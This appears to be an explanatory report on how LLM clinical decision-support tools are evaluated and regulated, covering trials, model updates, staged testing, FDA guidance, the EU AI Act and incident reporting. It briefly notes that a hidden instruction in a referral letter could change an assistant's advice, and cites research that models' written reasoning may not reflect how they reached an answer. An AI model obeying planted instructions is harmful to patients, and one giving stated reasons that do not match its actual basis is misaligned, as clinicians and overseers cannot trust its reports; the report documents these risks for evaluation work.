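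Hospitals can be slow to replace a weak tool. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the Epic model, about as many as the 95 using the second. Evidence from live use is also limited for other prediction tools. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies, of which only 24% involved prospective deployment. Almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a particular hospital.

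### How a clinic's own care changes the benefit

An LLM assistant has more mistakes to correct where care is already worse. Suppose it leads clinicians to correct 30% of their wrong plans but also to spoil 3% of their sound ones. In a clinic where 40 of 100 plans are wrong, it fixes 12 and spoils about 2, a net gain of about 10. In a clinic where only 5 of 100 are wrong, it fixes 1.5 and spoils almost 3, a net loss of about 1. With these figures, the assistant helps only where more than about 9% of plans are wrong.

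However, poor unassisted care doesn't guarantee a large benefit. In Kano, the physicians found errors in most of the health workers' unassisted plans, yet the LLM hardly improved them. Less experienced staff have more to gain from good advice, but they may also take a less complete history and have more trouble recognising bad advice. In the example, they could start with more wrong plans, correct a smaller share of them and spoil more sound ones. A trial in one group of staff therefore can't show whether the LLM would improve or worsen care in a very different group.

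The tests and drugs available at a clinic can increase or reduce an assistant's benefit. A clinic without a laboratory will gain little from an assistant that helps mainly by suggesting tests clinicians have forgotten. It might gain more from one that accounts for what the clinic lacks and helps decide which patients need to travel to a hospital. In a well-equipped private clinic, an assistant that readily suggests tests could lead to unnecessary ones.

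### Software that changes faster than trials

A trial usually takes a year or more to plan, run and publish, but LLM products change within months. By the time the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o appeared, Wu's team had tested physicians with GPT-5.4.

Besides changing the model, a supplier may rewrite the standing instructions, add medical sources or change when a warning appears. New sources can matter as much as a new model. Wind and colleagues found that the material supplied with a question explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family explained 8%. The 45% figure is probably higher than it would be in practice, because some of the material came from a clinician who knew the answer.

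Updating a model's sources does not ensure that the model follows them. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that models often adopted only part of a revised guideline and sometimes mixed old and new advice. Explicitly telling the models to prioritize the new guideline reduced the problem.

A new version can be better on average and still get some answers wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this a negative flip. Suppose an update raises the number of correct answers on 500 cases from 425 to 440. It may have fixed 40 answers and broken 25. If the broken ones include drug doses for children, a children's clinic could be worse off.

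When a model is upgraded, the number of answers that get worse can depend on the prompt as well as the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this in a non-medical task, judging whether documents answered a search query. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, 4.8% of judgements got worse with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a more structured one. A clinic that has written a detailed prompt for one model therefore can't assume it will work as well with the next.

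### Whether a better model would change old results

Some people discount disappointing trials because the models tested are now outdated. This is a good argument when the model's own mistakes limited the benefit. In ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed's leading diagnosis was right in only a third of cases, so the trial provides little evidence of what doctors could achieve with a tool that was right in 80%.

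The argument applies equally to favourable results. A trial that found no serious harm with GPT-4o is weak evidence about the safety of a later model that behaves differently. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that GPT-5 accepted an invented medical detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Adding one instruction cut GPT-5's rate to about 8%.

The opposing view is that better models do not remove other obstacles, such as low uptake, interruptions to work and patients who never receive the treatment. In the earlier hypothetical, the assistant flags 80 of 100 risky prescriptions and 36 patients take the safer medicine. A perfect model would flag all 100, but if clinicians still changed only half, 45 patients would take the safer medicine. If clinicians using the old model were persuaded to change 80% of the flagged prescriptions, about 58 patients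 would take it.

These obstacles depend partly on the model's quality, though. Clinicians may open an assistant more often and follow it more closely if it gives fewer useless warnings. But the evidence so far suggests this effect has limits, since doctors opened SHAKED less and less even though experts approved almost all of its sampled advice.

The relevance of an old null result therefore depends on why the trial found no effect. If the advice was wrong, a much better model should be tested in a new trial. If clinicians ignored sound advice, the result remains relevant until someone shows that a new version changes their behaviour. If the trial was too small, as the Kenyan trial was for detecting effects on deaths and admissions, the result was inconclusive even for the model it tested.

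### Testing before launch and after each update

A hospital can first run the assistant on its own records without showing staff the advice, to check how often the advice is wrong, how many warnings staff would see and whether the tool recommends tests or drugs the hospital lacks. If reviewers find harmful advice in 20 of 200 cases, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%, which is precise enough to reject a bad tool. But if only 20 of those patients needed an interpreter and the advice was harmful for two of them, the rate for that group could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The hospital would need to include extra patients from small groups to estimate their rates more precisely.

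The second measure is to rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to the model, instructions or sources. McKinney and colleagues recommend naming the exact version tested, repeating each case and comparing versions on the same cases. Omar's team did much of this when they gave GPT-5 a fixed set of 500 emergency cases with 32 patient labels. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label as much as GPT-4o's had. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

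The hospital should also run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary by chance. In the example with 25 broken answers, if the old version's second run gets 10 previously correct answers wrong, perhaps 10 of the 25 are due to chance. Specialists can then review the broken answers for possible harm, since one dangerous new mistake may outweigh several small improvements.

Such tests can be cheap to run. The pain study analysed 58,080 responses, and those from paid online services cost less than $15. Having specialists grade free-text advice costs far more. The hospital also has to keep the cases private and update the answers when guidelines change. A fixed test can't show how clinicians will respond to the new version, so the hospital needs to watch uptake and incident reports after launch.

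Trials can also allow the software to change. Researchers would randomise clinicians to work with whatever version of the assistant is current or without it. They would set rules in advance for accepting updates and record which version each patient's clinician used. The main result would then be the effect of a regularly updated service, which is what a hospital buys.

The drawback is that the result averages over versions. If three versions each cover a third of the patients, the confidence interval for each version will be about 1.7 times as wide as for the whole trial. Comparing patients before and after an update would also be misleading, because other things may have changed. Researchers can avoid this by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of the assistant's users first. That requires the supplier to keep the old version running for a while, which also lets a hospital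 switch back if the new one fails its tests.

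## What studies leave unmeasured and what regulators require

A hospital can test an assistant on its own records before launch, but it usually has to rely on published studies and regulators' decisions to choose which product to test. Most published studies measure how good an LLM's answers are, and regulators can let a tool onto the market without evidence that patients do better.

### What 247 studies measured

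*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 247 studies of medical LLMs by what they measured.

| Subject | Studies | Share of 247 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 143 | 57.9% |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | 93 | 37.7% |
| Control of harmful information | 23 | 9.3% |
| Robustness, such as giving consistent answers | 17 | 6.9% |
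| Privacy | 2 | 0.8% |
| Security | 0 | 0% |

Some of these categories are broader than their names suggest. "Fairness and inclusiveness" includes ratings of whether an answer was concise or comprehensive, so the number of studies that compared groups of patients may be far below 93. GPT-5 mini helped sort the measures, and the team checked the result with an automatic consistency test instead of human raters. The test checked only whether the sorting followed its own rules, so it can't show whether those rules made sense.

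The review probably missed some research on security. It included only studies with a numerical score, but a security test may produce a list of weaknesses instead. It also searched titles for general terms such as "evaluation", which might not appear in the title of a paper about attacks on medical chatbots. Still, it found no security tests in 247 studies, which suggests they were rare.

Accuracy scores don't measure privacy or security. An assistant can give excellent advice while sending patients' records to a company that keeps them too long. Someone could also hide an instruction in a referral letter that changes what the assistant recommends.

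The search ended on 15 January 2025, so the review describes an early period of research. The search was too early to include NOHARM or the Kenyan safety study of AI Consult, which both measured potential harm directly.

### What trials in primary care left out

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or older software, all of them in North America or Europe. Its search ended in June 2025, a year before the Kenyan trial of AI Consult appeared.

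The tools helped most consistently with workflow in structured tasks such as screening and referral. Effects on patients were limited and inconsistent. Naye's team rated the risk of bias as high in all four experimental studies and as serious or critical in the other seven, so even the favourable results are uncertain.

Only two of the 11 studies had specified safety outcomes in advance. The safety problems they reported were mainly technical malfunctions and self-reported side effects, which would miss many of the errors AI assistants make. If an assistant fails to suggest a kidney test, for example, the software has not malfunctioned, and the patient may feel no different for months.

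None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. Without those figures, a study that finds no benefit can't show whether the advice was poor or the clinicians ignored good advice.

Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, reviewed ten AI studies published by the end of 2025. Only two of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In the trial on muscle and joint pain, patients who received usual care did better on one measure of physical function.

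The results for detecting disease were mixed. Software that reads electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. A dementia marker based on health records did not raise diagnoses when clinics used it alone, but did when they combined it with a patient questionnaire.

Accuracy scores can also omit failures that occur before the AI gives an answer. A glaucoma tool detected 65% of cases among 277 people, but the study had recruited 414 and the rest had no usable images. If glaucoma was equally common among the rest, the tool found only about 43% of all cases (65% × 277 ÷ 414).

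Reviewers also disagree about the quality of the same evidence. Both reviews include at least two of the same randomised trials, one of electrocardiogram software and one of an asthma tool. Naye's team rated the trials' risk of bias as high, while Jain's team rated it as only "some concerns".

### Follow-up, costs and funding

The 11 studies in Naye's review lasted from about one to 12 months, with a median of about six. That is long enough to see whether staff keep using a tool, but usually too short to measure lost skills or the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

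There is little information on costs. An earlier abstract of the review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, mentions only isolated studies suggesting better cost-effectiveness. McKinney and colleagues recommend counting the staff time needed to use a model and the cost-effectiveness of the care that results from its advice, as well as the price of each query.

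Staff time can cost more than the software. In Penda's 2025 study, visits took 3.4 minutes longer with AI Consult. If a clinician costs $6 an hour, that time costs 34 cents, compared with 4 cents per patient for the LLM in the later trial. That trial found no difference in consultation length, so the total cost depends on how clinicians use the tool.

Industry funded five of the 11 studies in Naye's review, and five reported at least one conflict of interest. The review's table of studies shows that six had one or both, three had neither, and the other two did not report their funding. An industry-funded study can be sound, but a developer who helps design one can choose an outcome on which the product is likely to do well. Registering the outcomes in advance and having outsiders analyse the data reduce that risk.

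### Evaluation in stages

Testing a tool in stages exposes few patients to it until there is some evidence that it is safe. McKinney and colleagues describe a hierarchy of evidence that starts with tests on past data, moves to silent running, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, and ends with a randomised comparison with routine care. Supervised use on a small scale can come before the randomised trial, and monitoring continues after launch.

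| Stage | Question | Main reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Offline testing on past or written cases | Is the output good enough to try? | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Silent running on live records | Does the tool cope with incomplete notes and current patients? | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Small supervised use | Can clinicians use it safely? | DECIDE-AI |
| Comparative trial | Does it improve care or health? | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |
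| Monitoring after launch | Do safety and benefit last? | None of these four |

TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models. Researchers following it should identify the model and its version, describe the data and prompts, and explain how they judged the answers. Readers can then tell, for example, whether a doctor or another LLM marked an answer as correct.

The DECIDE-AI guideline covers a tool's first use in live care. The four-week study of SHAKED in an emergency department was at roughly this stage. Naye's team used the guideline to sort safety information into harm to patients, faults in the AI system, and whether clinicians agreed with or rejected its advice. The guideline also covers whether patients helped plan the evaluation, which none of the 11 studies reported.

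SPIRIT-AI applies to a trial's protocol, which researchers write before they recruit patients, and CONSORT-AI applies to the report of its results. Under both guidelines, researchers should state the software version, the data it needs, what happens when data are missing or poor, how the software's output enters the clinician's decision, and how they will look for errors or have looked for them. Comparing the protocol with the report can reveal whether a team changed its main outcome after seeing the data.

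Following a reporting guideline makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make it good. A trial that follows 40 patients for a month and measures only whether doctors liked the tool could still report every item on the CONSORT-AI checklist. A team can also skip the analysis of errors under CONSORT-AI if it explains why.

Matsuoka's own review shows the limits of such checklists. The team followed PRISMA, the standard guideline for reporting systematic reviews, but registered the review in June 2026, 17 months after searching for studies. Readers therefore can't use the registration to check whether the team chose its methods before seeing the studies.

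### Which tools the FDA reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and software can count as a device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. The FDA's current guidance on the exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. It is not legally binding, but it describes how the agency intends to apply the law.

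Software for health professionals falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals such as an electrocardiogram, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
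4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for that software. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

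Small differences in what a tool does can move it in or out of review, as these examples from the guidance show.

| Outside device review in practice | Subject to device review |
|---|---|
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
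| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Warns that a drug is unsuitable for a patient with asthma | Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke |

An assistant that warned against ibuprofen for the market trader with the painful knee could probably meet the first three criteria. It would read a typed kidney result, and the guidance's examples of exempt software include programs that warn when a drug conflicts with an existing illness. The fourth criterion is harder for an LLM to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe how the developers built and validated it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing information, such as an absent kidney test.

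An LLM can easily write a reason for its advice, but the reason may not reflect how it reached that advice. McKinney and colleagues cite research in which cutting short a model's written reasoning, or putting errors into it, often left the final answer unchanged. A doctor can still check the stated reason against a guideline to judge whether the advice is defensible.

The criterion also depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, but many do not review it effectively. The FDA accounts for this partly by treating software for urgent decisions as a device, because people rely more on automated suggestions when time is short.

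Tools with the strongest evidence on patient outcomes can therefore face more regulation than tools with weaker evidence. Software that analyses an electrocardiogram is a device, and trials of some versions have counted deaths. A general assistant that reads only notes may avoid review altogether. This difference makes some sense, because a mistake in an emergency can kill before anyone notices it, but a general assistant may influence many more decisions.

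### Changes under way in the United States

The FDA's January guidance loosened the rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, said its conditions went beyond the law and held back innovation. On 7 January the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Covington and Sheppard Mullin are law firms that advise companies on these rules.

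The FDA is now considering how to regulate devices that contain generative AI, including LLMs. Its discussion paper of 18 August (FDA, 2026) covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper asks for comments and creates no new requirements. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that suggests moisturisers to a doctor would therefore rank far below one that orders chemotherapy by itself.

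### The European rules and their dates

In the European Union, AI that counts as a medical device must comply with the Medical Device Regulation and will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk requirements.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where product rules already give equal protection |
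| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on plans for monitoring AI after launch |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for stand-alone systems on the AI Act's list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The 2028 date applies to AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers rejected a proposal to remove medical devices from the AI Act's main high-risk regime.

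A company that sells the first unit of an assistant before August 2028 can keep selling the same assistant without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as significant. It will matter a great deal whether replacing the underlying LLM counts as a significant change, since companies often replace it within months.

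The Medical Device Regulation already requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer uses clinical data to show that the device is safe and performs as intended. The data can come from published research as well as new studies, so manufacturers do not have to run a randomised trial of patient outcomes for every tool. Prof. Valmed, for example, had a European CE mark, yet doctors in the ALLIANCE trial were no more accurate with it than with ordinary resources.

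| Rules | Evidence required | Must it include patient outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| US software that meets all four criteria | None for FDA review, though the guidance recommends describing validation studies to users | No |
| US device similar to one already on sale | Evidence that it is equivalent in safety and effectiveness | Usually not |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Clinical evaluation of safety and performance | Not for every device |
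| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Evidence on risks such as bias, inaccuracy, unpredictable behaviour and cyberattack | No |

All of these rules depend partly on what the maker intends the product for. The device rules may not apply to a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use, even if a doctor asks it about a patient.

### Reporting harm after launch

US and European manufacturers must report certain serious incidents involving their devices to the authorities. American hospitals have reporting duties too, and clinicians can report problems voluntarily. In the United States, these duties generally don't cover software that doesn't meet the definition of a device, so reports about such an assistant may reach only the hospital or the supplier.

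The EU's AI Act also imposes duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists these duties among the provisions with a grace period.

An AI system's part in an injury is hard to recognise because a clinician makes the final decision. If the market trader's kidneys fail after she takes ibuprofen, the incident form will probably record a prescribing error. Whoever fills it in may not know that the AI system showed a green tick beside the prescription. The clinician may not remember the tick, and the hospital may not have saved a record of it.

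Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the advice, because an LLM's answers vary and the supplier may have changed the model since the incident. To establish what happened, they need a record of the exact text the model received, its reply, the software version, the time and what the clinician did next. Even with this record, they have to judge whether the clinician would have made the same mistake without the assistant.

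Suppose an assistant contributes to 40 serious injuries a year across a group of hospitals. If staff report one injury in five and recognise the assistant's role in a quarter of those reports, only two reports will mention it. Naye and colleagues cite databases with thousands of AI incidents and hazards from the past decade, but we can't calculate a rate of harm from these counts because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often people used the systems safely.

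Small clinics also see too few injuries to notice a change in risk. If a clinic with 10,000 visits a year averages one serious injury caused by prescribing, an assistant that doubled the risk would raise the average to two. But if such injuries happen independently, the clinic would have two or more in about 26% of years without any increase in risk. Ten such clinics together would average ten injuries a year, and would have 20 or more by chance in only about 0.3% of years. Pooling reports therefore makes a doubling much easier to detect, provided the clinics count injuries in the same way.

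### Trials first or monitored early use

People who want trials before wide use can point to promising tools that disappointed, such as Epic's sepsis model. In Kano, health workers liked an LLM that hardly improved their plans, in the judgement of physicians who examined the same patients. A clinic that relied on the workers' opinions would have kept it. Naye and colleagues conclude that the evidence on safety in primary care is too weak to support confident routine use.

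Trials also become harder to run once a tool is in general use. Clinicians may refuse to join a comparison group that works without it, and a company already selling the tool has less reason to pay for a study that could produce unfavorable results.

The case for monitored early use is that waiting can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, argues that poorly designed rules could delay access to useful tools. This argument is strongest where care is poor and no specialist is available. Trials also lag behind the software, and only wide use involves enough patients to detect rare harms. While they wait, doctors can use general chatbots, which their hospitals may not monitor.

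The Kenyan trial of AI Consult allows a rough comparison between waiting for better evidence and using the tool now. Its main estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that held for every visit, a network with 500,000 visits a year that waited two years for a better trial would miss the chance to prevent about 5,000 failures. The confidence interval runs from 13,000 prevented to 1,000 caused. Over the same million visits, the trial's safety data could not rule out about 640 serious injuries caused by the tool. Many of the failures would be return visits for symptoms that had not cleared up, so a much smaller number of serious injuries could outweigh the benefit of preventing them.

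The choice therefore depends largely on whether monitoring would detect harm in time and whether anyone would act on it. Ordinary incident reports are too incomplete for this. A network can do better by introducing the assistant to its clinics in random order and comparing deaths, hospital admissions and prescriptions between clinics that have it and clinics still waiting for it. The network should agree in advance on which results would make it stop. This approach suits tools whose mistakes clinicians can usually catch and correct. A tool that chooses doses of dangerous drugs needs a trial before wide use, because a single mistake could be fatal.

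Someone also has to pay for the monitoring. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for their products' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers know the most about their models and when they change, but only the clinic can see what happened to the patient, so developers need the clinic's records to monitor harm.
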